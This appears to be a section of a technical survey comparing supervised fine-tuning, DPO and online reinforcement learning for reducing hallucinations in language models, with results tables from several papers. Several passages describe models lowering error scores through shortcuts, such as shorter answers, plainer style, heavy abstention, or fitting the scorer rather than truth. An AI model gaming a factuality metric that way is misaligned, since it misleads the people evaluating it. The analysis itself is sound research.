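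Wu and colleagues tried to avoid refusals altogether. Their method, UNIT, leaves the human answer intact and adds a "reflection" at the end that lists the claims the model is uncertain about. When the model was trained on all of LFRQA, its answers were about as truthful and helpful as those of ordinary SFT. The warnings were much less successful, with a balanced accuracy of 54.2% on biographies and 51.2% on WildHalu. Random flagging would score 50% on either. Balanced accuracy averages the share of false claims flagged and the share of true claims left alone, so 54.2% means that the model flagged false claims only about 8 percentage points more often than true ones.

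Most of that weakness comes from the uncertainty measure used to build the targets. The trained models reproduced the measure reasonably well, with balanced accuracies of about 70% when they had enough data. But when Wu and colleagues applied the measure directly to the test answers, it separated true claims from false ones with a balanced accuracy of at most about 62%, even at the best possible threshold.

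## Training on preference pairs made from the same samples

A scorer that is too rough to sort individual claims may still rank whole answers fairly well, because some of its errors cancel out over a long answer. That ranking is enough to build preference pairs, and the developer doesn't have to write or edit targets, since both answers in a pair can be samples from a model. Tian and colleagues described the basic procedure for factuality in 2023, and most later methods change one or two of its steps.

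### From ten answers to forty-five pairs

The developer samples $n$ answers to each prompt and scores each one for accuracy. The developer then compares every pair of answers to the same prompt, marks the higher-scoring one as preferred and drops ties, which gives at most $\binom{n}{2}$ preference pairs per prompt. The developer fine-tunes the model on all the sampled answers, then runs DPO on the preference pairs, starting from the fine-tuned model.

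In the first version of their paper, Tian and colleagues sampled ten short biographies of each of 296 people. Ten biographies give 45 pairs per person, so there were at most $296\times45=13{,}320$ pairs. The version they published at ICLR in 2024 used 288 people for training, which allows at most 12,960 pairs. For medical questions, they sampled six answers to each of six questions about 150 conditions, which allows at most 13,500 pairs. All the answers came from Llama-1 7B, even when the model being trained was Llama-2 7B.

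The 45 pairs per person reuse the same ten answers, so they are far from independent. At the first step of DPO, the model still equals its reference model and every pair pushes equally hard. An answer ranked $r$-th out of ten wins $10-r$ comparisons and loses $r-1$, which makes its net push proportional to

$$(10-r)-(r-1)=11-2r.$$

The table compares this with other ways to use the same ten answers. Each row has its own scale, so values are comparable only within a row.

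| Training | Best | 2nd | 5th | 6th | Worst |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SFT on all samples | +1 | +1 | +1 | +1 | +1 |
| Best-of-n fine-tuning | +1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| DPO, best against worst | +1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | −1 |
| DPO, all pairs | +9 | +7 | +1 | −1 | −9 |

Tian and colleagues' experiment compares the last row with the first and has no model trained as in the second.

### Scoring with Wikipedia or with the model's own consistency

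Tian and colleagues tried two kinds of scorer. The first was FActScore. They used GPT-3.5 to extract the claims and a small Llama model, fine-tuned for fact-checking, to compare them with the subject's Wikipedia article.

The second scoring method needs no reference text. GPT-3.5 turns each claim into a question, such as "What instrument does Yo-Yo Ma play?", and Llama-1 7B answers it 20 times. A program groups the answers that agree, and the claim's score is the share of answers in the largest group. The original answer's score is the average of its claims' scores. The questions need to be specific, because "What does Yo-Yo Ma play?" might also draw the answer "basketball" and make the model look less sure than it is.

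A variant called expected confidence adds up the squared shares of all the groups. If the model gives 1955 as a birth year 70% of the time and 1953 the other 30%, the claim scores 0.7 under the first rule and $0.7^2+0.3^2=0.58$ under the variant. Under either rule, a biography gets the same score whichever of the two years it gives, and a model that is consistently wrong gets the maximum score. This scorer therefore gives higher scores to answers about subjects on which the model is consistent. That should still help if confident answers are usually right, but only the Wikipedia scorer can directly score the right year above the wrong one.

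### Results against SFT, chat training and decoding methods

The ICLR version tests the models on 125 other people and 100 other medical conditions. These results for Llama-2 7B are the average numbers of true and false claims per answer. On medical questions, a true claim also had to be relevant to count.

| Model | Biographies: true / false | Precision | Medical: true / false | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
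| SFT on all samples | 13.47 / 6.49 | 68.7% | 10.68 / 6.22 | 62.7% |
| … with ITI | 13.30 / 5.56 | 71.2% | 9.40 / 4.25 | 69.0% |
| … with DoLa | 13.25 / 6.50 | 68.4% | 9.87 / 6.06 | 62.7% |
| Llama-2-Chat | 21.41 / 6.30 | 77.4% | 9.61 / 6.69 | 61.9% |
| DPO, Wikipedia scorer | 19.32 / 2.76 | 88.0% | 13.29 / 2.97 | 80.9% |
| DPO, confidence scorer | 11.74 / 3.51 | 78.3% | 12.94 / 5.26 | 70.6% |
| DPO, expected confidence | 12.68 / 3.69 | 79.7% | 12.80 / 5.19 | 71.0% |

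ITI (inference-time intervention) shifts the network's activations in a direction that separates true claims from false ones. DoLa (decoding by contrasting layers) chooses tokens by comparing the predictions of different layers. Neither method changes the SFT model's parameters. Llama-2-Chat is Meta's chat model, trained with RLHF on human preferences.

DPO with the Wikipedia scorer produced more true claims and fewer false ones than the SFT baseline in both tasks, so it ranks higher however one weighs true claims against false ones. The weighting does matter in the comparison with Llama-2-Chat on biographies, because the chat model states two more true claims. The DPO model is better there only if the harm of a false claim is more than about 0.6 times the benefit of a true one. The first version had a similar pattern, with 12.19 true and 5.19 false claims for SFT, 17.06 and 2.00 for the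 Wikipedia scorer, and 11.31 and 2.06 for the confidence scorer.

Training with the confidence scorer shortened the biographies, with the Llama-2 model making 24% fewer claims than its SFT baseline and the Llama-1 model 39% fewer. On medical questions, training with the same scorer led Llama-2 to make more true claims and fewer false ones, an improvement that is harder to attribute to shorter answers.

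The same DPO had a much smaller effect on Llama-2-Chat. With the Wikipedia scorer, precision rose from 77.4% to 82.1% on biographies and from 61.9% to 66.7% on medical questions. Training on one task and testing on the other gave gains of 2.2 and 1.6 points, so some of what the model learned carried over between subjects, though not much.

To check that DPO had not just exploited FActScore, Tian and colleagues asked human evaluators to count the facts and errors in 25 answers from each Llama-1 model:

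| Task | Judge | SFT | DPO, Wikipedia scorer | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Biographies | People | 58.2% | 84.6% | 26.4 |
| Biographies | FActScore | 66.9% | 92.1% | 25.2 |
| Medical questions | People | 66.2% | 83.8% | 17.6 |
| Medical questions | FActScore | 53.4% | 80.6% | 27.2 |

Human evaluators also found a gain in both tasks. On medical questions, the gain measured by FActScore was about 50% larger than the one they found, but there were too few answers per model to tell whether that difference would persist in a larger sample.

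The writing style changed too. In the first version, GPT-4 judged the Wikipedia-scored model less conversational than SFT on 77.5% of 40 questions for Llama-1 and 65.6% of 32 for Llama-2. Tian and colleagues describe simpler sentences, and biographies that give accurate facts out of chronological order. In the later version, GPT-4 preferred the Wikipedia-scored model's fluency to SFT's on 33% of samples, and the confidence-scored model's on 75%.

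Their sample biographies of the film director Greta Gerwig show the kind of errors that remain. The SFT biography includes a Tony nomination for directing, which she never had. The Wikipedia-scored one is shorter and leaves that out, but adds a Best Actress nomination for *Lady Bird*, which she directed but didn't act in.

### How the baseline moves the headline

The abstract of the first version reports a 58% lower error rate on biographies and 40% lower on medical questions, both against Llama-2-Chat. The ICLR abstract gives 53% and 50%. Neither pair of numbers uses the SFT model as the baseline. The ICLR table implies these reductions for the Wikipedia-scored model:

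| Compared with | Biographies: error rate | Biographies: false claims | Medical: error rate | Medical: false claims |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SFT on all samples | 62% | 57% | 49% | 52% |
| Llama-2-Chat | 47% | 56% | 50% | 56% |

On biographies, the reduction in error rate is 15 points larger when the baseline is the SFT model rather than Llama-2-Chat, but the reduction in false claims is almost the same. Llama-2-Chat produces about as many false claims as the SFT model but many more true ones, so its error rate is lower. The reported reduction in error rate therefore depends on how many claims the baseline produces.

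The table is also inconsistent with the ICLR abstract. In the table, the error rate on biographies falls from 22.6% to 12.0%, a reduction of 47%. The new rate is 53% of the old one, so the abstract may give the share of the error rate that remained instead of the reduction. On medical questions, both figures are about 50%, so this mistake wouldn't be noticeable there.

The two versions also provide an accidental experiment on Llama-1, where the SFT baseline changed and the DPO model hardly did:

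| Llama-1 7B, biographies | SFT: true / false | DPO, Wikipedia scorer: true / false | Fall in false claims |
|---|---|---|---|
| First version | 13.78 / 12.16 | 14.81 / 3.75 | 69% |
| ICLR version | 13.54 / 6.54 | 14.51 / 3.74 | 43% |

The DPO model's precision is 81.2% in both versions. The people in the test set differ between versions, so the SFT model's higher score in the second may not reflect a better model. Still, DPO appears to remove more than two thirds of the false claims in the first version and well under half in the second.

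### Imitating the best sample first

Chen, Kulikov and colleagues (2025), in *Learning to Reason for Factuality*, come closer to the missing comparison. They trained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct to write out its reasoning before answering. For the supervised stage, they sampled ten answers to each of 3,000 prompts and kept the one with the highest VeriScore precision. For DPO, they sampled ten answers to each of 4,000 other prompts and made one pair per prompt. These are the averages over six test sets of long answers, with GPT-4o judging how often it preferred the trained model's answer to the original's:

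| Model | Precision | True claims | Win rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 45.0% | 23.5 | – |
| SFT on the best of ten | 55.9% | 17.5 | 51.0% |
| … then DPO | 67.8% | 25.7 | 37.8% |

SFT on the best samples accounted for 10.9 of the 22.8 points gained. DPO added the other 11.9 and recovered the true claims that SFT had lost, so ranking the samples helped here beyond selecting good answers to imitate. DPO's gain over SFT ranged from 4.6 points on LongFact, a set of questions about specific concepts and objects, to 24.3 on the human-verified hard prompts of the Factory benchmark.

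The comparison still gives DPO some advantage, because its training included 4,000 prompts that were not used for SFT. A second round of SFT on the best answers to those prompts would show how much the extra prompts contributed. On most prompts, GPT-4o rated the original model's answers above the DPO model's, but this was not true for the SFT model, so part of DPO's gain in precision came with answers that people would be less inclined to read.

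Chen and colleagues choose pairs by stricter rules than Tian and colleagues do. The two answers must differ by more than 10 points in precision and by at most 10% in length. For each prompt, they take the qualifying pair with the largest gap in precision, and they drop prompts that have none. This left about 3,700 pairs.

Requiring a minimum score gap between the two answers in a pair reduces mislabeling from scoring errors. If the scorer's error on a single answer has a standard deviation of 5 points, it will mislabel about 39% of pairs whose true gap is 2 points, but only 8% of those whose true gap is 10. Tian and colleagues used every pair, including many that were doubtful, though the large number of pairs probably reduced the harm.

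### When both answers lose probability

The DPO loss can fall even while both answers become less likely. *Unintentional Unalignment* (2024) calls the drop in the preferred answer's probability "likelihood displacement". In *Learning Dynamics of LLM Finetuning*, Ren and Sutherland (2024) found that all the tracked answers that resembled the preferred or rejected one became less likely during DPO. SFT, by contrast, rarely lowers the probability of its targets.

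The lost probability has to go somewhere, and they trace it to the softmax, the function that turns a model's raw scores (logits) into probabilities. If a step of size $\eta$ pushes down the rejected token $y^-$, the logit of token $i$ changes by

$$\Delta z_i=\eta\,\big(\pi_i-\mathbb{1}[i=y^-]\big).$$

Every other token's logit rises in proportion to its current probability, so the most likely token rises most. After the probabilities are rescaled to sum to 1, less likely tokens can end up lower than they started. Ren and Sutherland call this the squeezing effect. Here is an invented case with four possible answers and $\eta=1$:

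| | Before | After penalising the 1% answer | After penalising the 60% answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model's favourite | 60% | 69.2% | 45.0% |
| Preferred answer | 25% | 20.3% | 35.9% |
| Another answer | 14% | 10.2% | 18.0% |
| Unlikely answer | 1% | 0.2% | 1.1% |

In the middle column, the rejected answer started with less than one percentage point of probability, yet the favourite gained more than 9 points. Nearly all of that gain came from the two other answers that were not rejected. In the last column, the rejected answer was the favourite, and every other answer gained probability.

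The example leaves out DPO's simultaneous push on the preferred answer. If each answer were one token and training could set the logits freely, the two $\pi_i$ terms would cancel and the preferred answer would always gain probability. With long answers, this guarantee no longer holds after the first word on which they differ, because the two pushes then apply in different contexts. Shared parameters can also be enough to break the guarantee. *Unintentional Unalignment* reports severe displacement in real models with a single prompt and one-token answers.

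Squeezing is worst when the rejected answer was already unlikely under the model. Rejected answers are often unlikely when people or other models wrote the pairs, and less often when the model itself did. Ren and Sutherland offer this as one reason why DPO usually works better on the model's own samples. FLAME's pairs with preferred answers written using retrieval gave poor results, probably because those answers contained facts unfamiliar to the model, which is another reason to use the model's own samples.

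On this account, Tian and colleagues' weak-looking baseline has an advantage as a starting point for DPO. SFT on every sample makes the answers that will later be rejected more likely before DPO pushes them down. SFT on only the best samples might leave those answers less likely and increase the squeezing. Ren and Sutherland also found that displacement gets worse when the supervised stage runs longer. The best supervised model to start DPO from may therefore not be the best one to compare DPO with, and a careful study could train both.

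Using the model's own samples doesn't prevent displacement, because those samples also tend to resemble one another. *DPO-Shift* (2025) identifies similarity between the preferred and rejected answers as an important cause of displacement, and finds the effect on test prompts as well as training prompts. Two biographies from one model, matched for length and differing in a few dates, are very similar. Matching answers this closely helps isolate factual differences but makes the pairs harder for DPO to separate.

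Displacement is harmless when an accurate biography becomes less likely and an equally accurate rewording takes its place. In *Unintentional Unalignment*, however, when the preferred and rejected tokens had similar meanings, the tokens that gained the most probability often meant the opposite of the preferred one. For factuality, two checks are useful: recording the log-probabilities of the preferred and rejected answers separately, and then counting true and false claims in fresh samples. The Wikipedia-scored Llama-2 model passes the second check, since it states more true claims than its SFT baseline.

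*Sharpness-Aware Minimization in Logit Space Efficiently Enhances Direct Preference Optimization* (2026) attributes squeezing to negative updates growing along directions where the loss curves sharply, and proposes an optimiser that discourages movement into sharply curved regions. But removing the negative updates altogether could be a mistake. *Understanding Negative Learning in Large Language Model Fine-tuning* (2025) separates DPO's upward and downward pushes and finds that, later in training, the downward push shapes the model's behaviour outside the training distribution. It suggests this may help explain why DPO generalises better than SFT.

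### Length and style as shortcuts

DPO learns any feature that separates preferred from rejected answers, whether or not it relates to truth. Length is the obvious example, since selecting by precision favours short answers. Chen and colleagues warn that without a length rule, DPO can learn to write much shorter answers.

DPO's loss can easily fall without the model learning anything about which claims are true, because an answer's log-probability is a sum over its tokens. Suppose the preferred answer has 200 tokens and the rejected one 300, and training lowers the log-probability of every token by 0.01. The preferred answer's log-probability falls by 2 and the rejected one's by 3. The gap between them grows by 1, which lowers the loss, even though both answers have become less likely.

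Dividing each log-probability by the answer's length removes this shortcut. *LFM2 Technical Report* (2025) uses length-normalised losses to train released models for general quality. Its pairs are made in a similar way, from five samples from the SFT model plus existing reference answers, with a jury of language models choosing the best and worst. Normalisation doesn't stop the model from learning that short answers win, so it complements length matching.

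Style is harder to match. If the more accurate samples are also plainer, DPO will probably teach the model to write plainly, which may be part of the change in tone that Tian and colleagues observed. A control run could use the same samples but prefer the shorter or plainer answer in each pair. Because this run would involve no fact-checking, any gain in precision would not be a gain in knowledge.

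### Later methods and their missing baselines

*Atomic Consistency Preference Optimization for Long-Form Question Answering* (2025) avoids external documents, as Tian and colleagues' confidence scorer does. It ranks a model's answers by a self-consistency score and trains the model to prefer the top answer to the bottom one. The two main baselines are the untuned model and FactAlign, which score 55.9 and 57.1 on biographies with Llama-3-8B-Instruct. The untuned model here is already a finished chat model. Neither baseline is SFT on the top-ranked answers, though that would be easy to add because the ranking already exists.

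*Reducing Hallucinations in LLMs via Factuality-Aware Preference Learning* (Chaduvula, Radwan and colleagues, 2026) instead starts from public preference pairs that other models or people wrote. GPT-4o-mini labels each answer as factual or hallucinated. If the preferred answer is hallucinated and the rejected one is factual, the paper's method, F-DPO, swaps them. A language model also creates extra hallucinated answers by inserting two or three errors into correct ones. The final set has 45,000 pairs.

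F-DPO then changes the loss for pairs in which only the rejected answer is hallucinated. With $m=\log\rho(y_w)-\log\rho(y_l)$ as DPO's usual gap, the loss on such a pair is

$$-\log\sigma\big(\beta\,(m-\lambda)\big),$$

and for all other pairs $\lambda$ is zero. In the main experiments $\lambda$ is 100. If $\beta$ were 0.1, ordinary DPO would push at 12% of its full strength once $m$ reached 20, while F-DPO would still push at more than 99.9% and would drop to half strength only at $m=100$. Such a persistent push on near-copies with inserted errors seems likely to cause displacement, so the preferred answers' probabilities would be worth watching.

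The paper's main result is that Qwen3-8B's hallucination rate fell from 0.424, measured on the public checkpoint without further training, to 0.084. Standard DPO on the same data lowered the rate to 0.302, and the test did not include an SFT model for comparison. Most of the further improvement came from the changed loss, which lowered the rate to 0.150 without any swapping. Adding only swapping to standard DPO lowered it to 0.280.

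"Hallucination rate" here means the share of answers that GPT-4o-mini scored below 5 out of 10 for factuality. In one of the paper's examples, an answer that helped with a request to break encryption scored 1, with the stated reason that it promoted illegal actions. F-DPO's answer, which declined the harmful part, scored 9. The rate therefore depends on whether a model refuses harmful requests as well as on whether its answers are true. The main test's prompts came from the same pool as the training data. On AlpacaEval, a separate set of 805 instructions, Qwen3-8B's rate rose slightly, from 0.017 to 0.030. On the main test, F-DPO had a lower rate than the untouched checkpoint for six of the seven models, but Gemma-2-2B's rate rose from 0.098 to 0.116.

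Chaduvula and colleagues do include SFT in a test of Qwen2.5-14B on 500 TruthfulQA questions. The table gives the share of questions on which the model favoured the single correct option:

| Training | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| None beyond the public checkpoint | 50.0% |
| SFT | 37.1% |
| SFT on factual answers | 39.3% |
| Standard DPO | 47.2% |
| F-DPO | 58.5% |
| SFT on factual answers, then F-DPO | 56.1% |

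F-DPO scores 8.5 points higher than the public checkpoint and 21.4 higher than SFT. The gain over SFT is larger because supervised training made the model worse on this test. An SFT baseline is therefore not necessarily harder to beat than the untouched model, and a comparison should include both. The order reversed when the models wrote their own answers to TruthfulQA. Both SFT models' answers overlapped more with the wording of the truthful reference answers than F-DPO's did, with BLEU-4 scores of 0.142 and 0.155 against 0.099, though overlap in wording is a poor guide to whether an answer is true.

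## Comparing with online reinforcement learning

Developers usually sample SFT targets and DPO pairs once, before training, so any errors in them stay in the data as the model changes. Online reinforcement learning samples new answers from the current model throughout training and scores them. Most comparisons published since August 2025 find it more accurate than SFT, sometimes by a wide margin. It is hard to tell how much of the gain comes from training online, because the online model often also gets a different reward, more scored answers or an incentive to abstain.

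Suppose a model often writes that a certain painter studied in Rome, which is false. If the most accurate of its sampled biographies mentions Rome, best-of-n fine-tuning teaches the model to repeat the error. DPO does the same if only the preferred answer contains it. Halfway through training, the model may switch to Florence, which is also false but doesn't appear in any pair in the dataset. An online method scores biographies the model has just written, so if the scorer detects the error, the next update makes the biography containing it less likely. Fresh samples should also reduce the squeezing effect that Ren and Sutherland found in DPO.

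### One step of GRPO

Let the model write eight biographies of the painter, of which two are free of errors and earn a reward of 1. The other six earn 0. The average reward is 0.25 and the standard deviation is $\sqrt{0.25\times0.75}=0.433$, so the two kinds of answer get the advantages

$$\frac{1-0.25}{0.433}=+1.73\qquad\text{and}\qquad\frac{0-0.25}{0.433}=-0.58.$$

This standard deviation divides by the group size, as in *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards Implicitly Incentivizes Correct Reasoning in Base LLMs* (2025). Software that divides by one less than the group size would give +1.62 and −0.54.

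Best-of-eight fine-tuning would imitate one of the two clean biographies and ignore the other seven. GRPO uses all eight, with positive and negative advantages that sum to zero. Every token in a biography gets the same advantage, so GRPO also pushes down the probability of true sentences in the six faulty biographies. If a sentence appears in all eight, the upward and downward pushes cancel, apart from the effect of differences in length.

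If only one biography were clean, its advantage would be +2.65 and each of the others would get −0.38. If all eight were clean, or none, every advantage would be zero and the model would learn nothing from the prompt. This is a particular problem for long answers, which are less often free of errors. For the same reason, an all-or-nothing reward favours saying less, even if the model's knowledge doesn't change. Selecting samples by precision has the same effect.

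*Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (2025) proves that GRPO with a right-or-wrong reward acts as a weighted contrastive loss, which makes it related to DPO. It also proves that this training raises the probability of success above the reference model's. Success means passing the scorer, so the result applies to truth only to the extent that the scorer is accurate.

### Binary RAR and its supervised baseline

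In *Train for Truth, Keep the Skills*, Chen, Asai and colleagues (2025) ran one of the most complete comparisons. They started from Qwen3 reasoning models with 8 and 4 billion parameters that had already finished their general training. The training prompts were real user requests, each with up to ten web pages saved in advance. For each new answer, a program retrieves eight passages from those pages, and Qwen3-32B checks whether the answer contradicts them. The binary retrieval-augmented reward (Binary RAR) is 1 if it finds no contradictions and 0 otherwise. This reward does not penalize omissions or claims that the passages don't address.

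For the supervised baseline, they sampled eight answers to each prompt and trained on the one with the largest share of supported claims, as measured by a version of VeriScore. For DPO, they paired the two answers with the largest gap in that share, provided their lengths differed by less than 10%. One reinforcement learning run used the VeriScore share as its reward and another used Binary RAR. All four trained models started directly from Qwen3. These are the average hallucination rates for the larger model, with its score on AlpacaEval, where a language model judges general helpfulness:

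| Qwen3-8B | Long answers | Short questions | AlpacaEval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 61.9% | 60.6% | 54.7 |
| SFT on the best of eight | 60.9% | 60.2% | 55.7 |
| DPO | 53.4% | 57.2% | 53.0 |
| Online RL, VeriScore | 40.6% | 42.3% | 42.2 |
| Online RL, Binary RAR | 37.5% | 27.6% | 53.9 |

SFT, DPO and the first reinforcement learning run all learned from the same scorer. On long answers, that run's rate was 20.3 points lower than SFT's and 12.8 lower than DPO's. Changing the reward lowered the rate by only another 3.1 points on long answers, but by 14.7 on short questions. For Qwen3-4B, the same change lowered the rate by 9.2 points on long answers and 20.3 on short questions. Comparing SFT directly with Binary RAR would therefore attribute a sizeable effect of the reward to online training.

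Chen, Asai and colleagues attribute the weak results of SFT and DPO to errors that remain in the fixed answers. This is plausible, because 76% of the claims in the starting model's biographies were false, and even the best of eight was probably mostly false. But even the 20.3 points don't measure the value of fresh answers alone, because reinforcement learning also made bad answers less likely and used many more samples. A typical run used 256,000 scored answers, from 2,000 steps with 16 prompts per step and eight answers per prompt. The VeriScore run stopped after 1,000 steps because longer training damaged other abilities. A useful control would repeat best-of-eight fine-tuning several times, each time with new samples from the current model.

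The gain on biographies came from leaving out false claims. The average number of claims fell from 30.0 to 13.6, but the number of correct ones fell only from 8.8 to 8.6. False claims therefore fell from 21.2 to 5.0, and almost any reader would accept losing 0.2 correct claims in exchange.

On short questions, the gain came from abstention. The published rates imply these outcomes per hundred questions:

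| | PopQA: right / wrong / abstained | GPQA: right / wrong / abstained |
|---|---|---|
| Start | 20.4 / 71.2 / 8.4 | 48.8 / 50.0 / 1.2 |
| Binary RAR | 18.0 / 26.8 / 55.2 | 44.2 / 28.3 / 27.5 |

When the researchers told the models to answer every question, accuracy hardly changed, going from 20.2% to 20.6% on PopQA and from 48.2% to 48.8% on GPQA, a set of graduate-level multiple-choice science questions. The model had learned when to decline but had not learned new facts. The abstract's "44.4% and 21.7% fewer incorrect answers" are differences in percentage points. The relative reductions are 62% and 43%.

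Binary RAR gives an abstention the same reward as a right answer. An answer with probability $p$ of being right gets an average reward of $p$, while an abstention gets 1, so abstaining is never worse. The drift penalty and early stopping keep the model answering. The starting model also matters, because Qwen3 already abstained on some questions and training could reinforce that.

The models mostly kept their general abilities. Across ten benchmarks of instruction following, knowledge, reasoning and coding, the average went from 61.6 to 62.2 for Qwen3-8B and from 58.7 to 58.2 for Qwen3-4B. The VeriScore run lowered these averages to 59.6 and 57.5. However, the researchers stopped training when a checkpoint lost more than 10% on any of these benchmarks, so they selected the models partly with the same tests they later used to evaluate them.

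### Starting reinforcement learning from the SFT model

Chen, Kulikov and colleagues instead ran GRPO from their SFT model, the one that had learned to reason by imitating the best of ten samples. DPO had started from the same model. For an answer with $F$ supported claims out of $T$, their reward is

$$R=\frac{F}{T+1}+\lambda\log(1+F)+\mu\,\mathbb{1}[\text{a judge prefers the answer to the original model's}].$$

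The terms reward precision, detail and relevance, and a malformed answer earns −1. The main model used $\lambda=0$ and $\mu=0.1$. These are its results and those of other settings, averaged over the same six test sets as before:

| Training after SFT | Precision | True claims | False claims | Win rate over the original model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | 67.8% | 25.7 | not reported | 37.8% |
| GRPO, precision only | 69.7% | 30.0 | 10.1 | 43.5% |
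| GRPO, precision and detail | 74.5% | 38.3 | 10.5 | 36.9% |
| GRPO, precision and relevance (main) | 68.1% | 29.0 | 10.8 | 54.4% |
| GRPO, all three, $\lambda=0.01$ | 67.1% | 32.8 | 12.8 | 51.8% |
| GRPO, all three, $\lambda=0.1$ | 67.0% | 44.2 | 17.0 | 45.7% |

The main model's precision is only 0.3 points higher than DPO's. Its clearer advantages are in helpfulness and detail, but the DPO pairs never rewarded relevance, so the precision-only run is the fairer comparison. That run gained 1.9 points of precision, 4.3 true claims and 5.7 points of win rate. Adding the relevance term raised the win rate by another 10.9 points. A developer could use a relevance judge to choose DPO pairs, which might give DPO part of that last gain.

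This is a much smaller advantage over DPO than the 12.8 points in the Qwen3 experiment. The models and training data differ, and DPO here started from an SFT model. SFT had improved Llama far more than best-of-eight fine-tuning improved Qwen3, perhaps because it taught Llama a new way of reasoning before answering. Like DPO, GRPO used extra prompts that SFT did not, which may explain part of its 12.2-point gain over SFT.

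The gain came from both more true claims and fewer false ones. The original Llama model averaged 23.5 true and 22.1 false claims, and the main model averaged 29.0 true and 10.8 false. Chen, Kulikov and colleagues trained with their own faster version of VeriScore and evaluated with the original, which makes overfitting to one implementation less likely. They did not have people check the answers, citing an earlier cost estimate of $4 per response.

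The VeriScore run in the Binary RAR comparison seems to have used a factuality score without a relevance term. Its drop on AlpacaEval therefore resembles the low win rate of the precision-only run here, and is little evidence about the full reward.

### Short questions and a reward for abstaining

*TruthRL* applies GRPO to short questions, with a reward of +1 for a right answer, 0 for abstaining and −1 for a wrong answer. Within a group, an abstention gets a positive advantage whenever wrong answers outnumber right ones, which matches the 50% confidence threshold that a penalty of 1 should produce. For example, with two right answers, two abstentions and four wrong answers, the advantages are +1.51, +0.30 and −0.90.

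The researchers ran GRPO directly on instruction-tuned models and compared it with three supervised baselines. The first learned reference answers. The second, rejection sampling fine-tuning (RFT), learned from the model's own reasoning when it led to the right answer. The third was a version of R-Tuning that replaced the reference answer with "I don't know" if all 256 sampled answers were wrong. RFT likewise used reasoning that ended in "I don't know" for those questions. All models trained on CRAG, a question-answering benchmark, and the test covered CRAG and three other question sets. The averages for Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct were:

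| Training | Without documents: right / wrong / abstained | With retrieved documents: right / wrong / abstained |
|---|---|---|
| None | 32.1 / 53.1 / 14.8 | 37.7 / 54.1 / 8.2 |
| SFT on reference answers | 24.8 / 75.2 / 0 | 41.1 / 58.9 / 0 |
| RFT | 31.7 / 56.8 / 11.5 | 37.7 / 53.5 / 8.8 |
| R-Tuning | 19.9 / 33.5 / 46.6 | 40.1 / 48.8 / 11.1 |
| GRPO, abstention scored as wrong | 36.7 / 63.3 / 0 | 52.2 / 47.7 / 0.1 |
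| TruthRL | 31.0 / 20.5 / 48.5 | 44.4 / 18.8 / 36.8 |

Without documents, TruthRL gave 54.7 fewer wrong answers per hundred questions than SFT on reference answers. R-Tuning gave 41.7 fewer by changing only the training targets, but it also gave fewer right answers than SFT, while TruthRL gave more. Compared with the untrained model, TruthRL's improvement without documents came entirely from abstaining. With documents, it also gave 6.7 more right answers per hundred questions.

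When GRPO training scored abstention as a wrong answer, the model stopped abstaining and, without documents, gave more wrong answers than before training. Kang and colleagues had found the same incentive in their PPO experiments.

A supervised model had the lowest hallucination rate in one setting, Qwen2.5-7B without documents, where R-Tuning answered 11.3% of questions wrongly and TruthRL 12.9%. However, R-Tuning answered only 9.8% correctly, compared with 18.6% for TruthRL. R-Tuning is therefore better only if a wrong answer counts more than 5.5 times as much as a right one, and at that weight a model that always abstained would beat both.

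The R-Tuning baseline could probably be stronger. It trained the model to answer whenever at least one of 256 samples was right, while TruthRL's reward favours abstaining below 50% confidence. Stricter labels would have brought the two rules closer. On GSM8K, a set of school maths problems outside the training data, R-Tuning abstained on 91.3% of questions, compared with 2.7% for TruthRL. SFT on reference answers cut accuracy there from 83.0% to 16.3%, presumably because short targets taught the model to skip its working.

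*TruthRL* also includes a more direct test of fresh samples. The researchers trained Llama with ordinary DPO and with iterative DPO, which builds new pairs from the latest model after each round. With retrieved documents, the published scores imply:

| Training | Right | Wrong |
|---|---|---|
| DPO | 41.0% | 51.1% |
| Iterative DPO, round 1 | 44.3% | 48.7% |
| Iterative DPO, round 2 | 45.6% | 45.7% |
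| Iterative DPO, round 3 | 44.3% | 31.7% |
| Iterative DPO, round 4 | 40.8% | 42.8% |
| TruthRL | 44.4% | 18.8% |

By the third round, training on new pairs had closed 60% of the gap in wrong answers between DPO and TruthRL, and accuracy nearly matched TruthRL's. The fourth round undid much of the improvement. Refreshing the data clearly helped, but each round also added more training, so these results do not fully isolate the effect of new data either.

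Labels that record what a model knows can also go out of date. When the researchers added their fixed "I don't know" labels to TruthRL's three-way reward, the overall score fell slightly. They think the labels stopped matching what the model knew as training changed it.

### Fewer errors or fewer claims

Later studies tested stricter rewards, and some reduced errors mainly by making models say less. In *Enhancing Reliability across Short and Long-Form QA via Reinforcement Learning*, Wang, Yang and colleagues (2025) started from two models that already reasoned well, MiMo-7B-RL and Qwen3-4B. For long answers, the main reward was 1 only if every claim was supported, with smaller penalties for bad formatting and thin content. They did not train an SFT model for comparison.

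With a summary of the model's reasoning included in the check, Qwen3-4B's claim accuracy rose from 28.7% to 75.7% on FActScore prompts and from 89.9% to 97.3% on LongFact. Multiplying accuracy by the average number of claims shows different trade-offs:

| Qwen3-4B | FActScore prompts: true / false claims | LongFact: true / false claims |
|---|---|---|
| Start | 4.8 / 11.8 | 20.3 / 2.3 |
| After training | 6.1 / 1.9 | 14.3 / 0.4 |

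On FActScore prompts, the trained model wrote more true claims and far fewer false ones. On LongFact, it wrote 6.0 fewer true claims and 1.9 fewer false ones, which is worthwhile only if a false claim does more than about three times as much harm as a true one does good. The trained Qwen models also refused about 30% of the FActScore prompts, and the answer-level accuracy counts a refusal as correct.

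Wang and colleagues' 2025 study also shows that models become more cautious before they become more accurate. On TriviaQA, MiMo's hallucination rate fell steeply during the first 40 steps, and its accuracy rose substantially only after that. A short reinforcement learning run may therefore mostly teach a model to abstain, which SFT with suitable targets can also do.

In *From Refuse to Richness*, Wang, Yang and colleagues (2026) tested whether rewarding content could prevent the loss of detail. They wrote a checklist of required and optional points for each question and compared several rewards, again without an SFT model. "Fully supported" below is the share of answers with no unsupported or contradicted sentences. The creative-writing score is the win rate against a fixed model.

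| Qwen3-4B reward | Fully supported | Checklist coverage | Claims | Creative writing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (start) | 21.4% | 45.9% | 16.0 | 20.8% |
| Support only | 41.2% | 33.4% | 11.7 | 10.8% |
| Checklist only | 9.7% | 54.6% | 36.0 | 37.6% |
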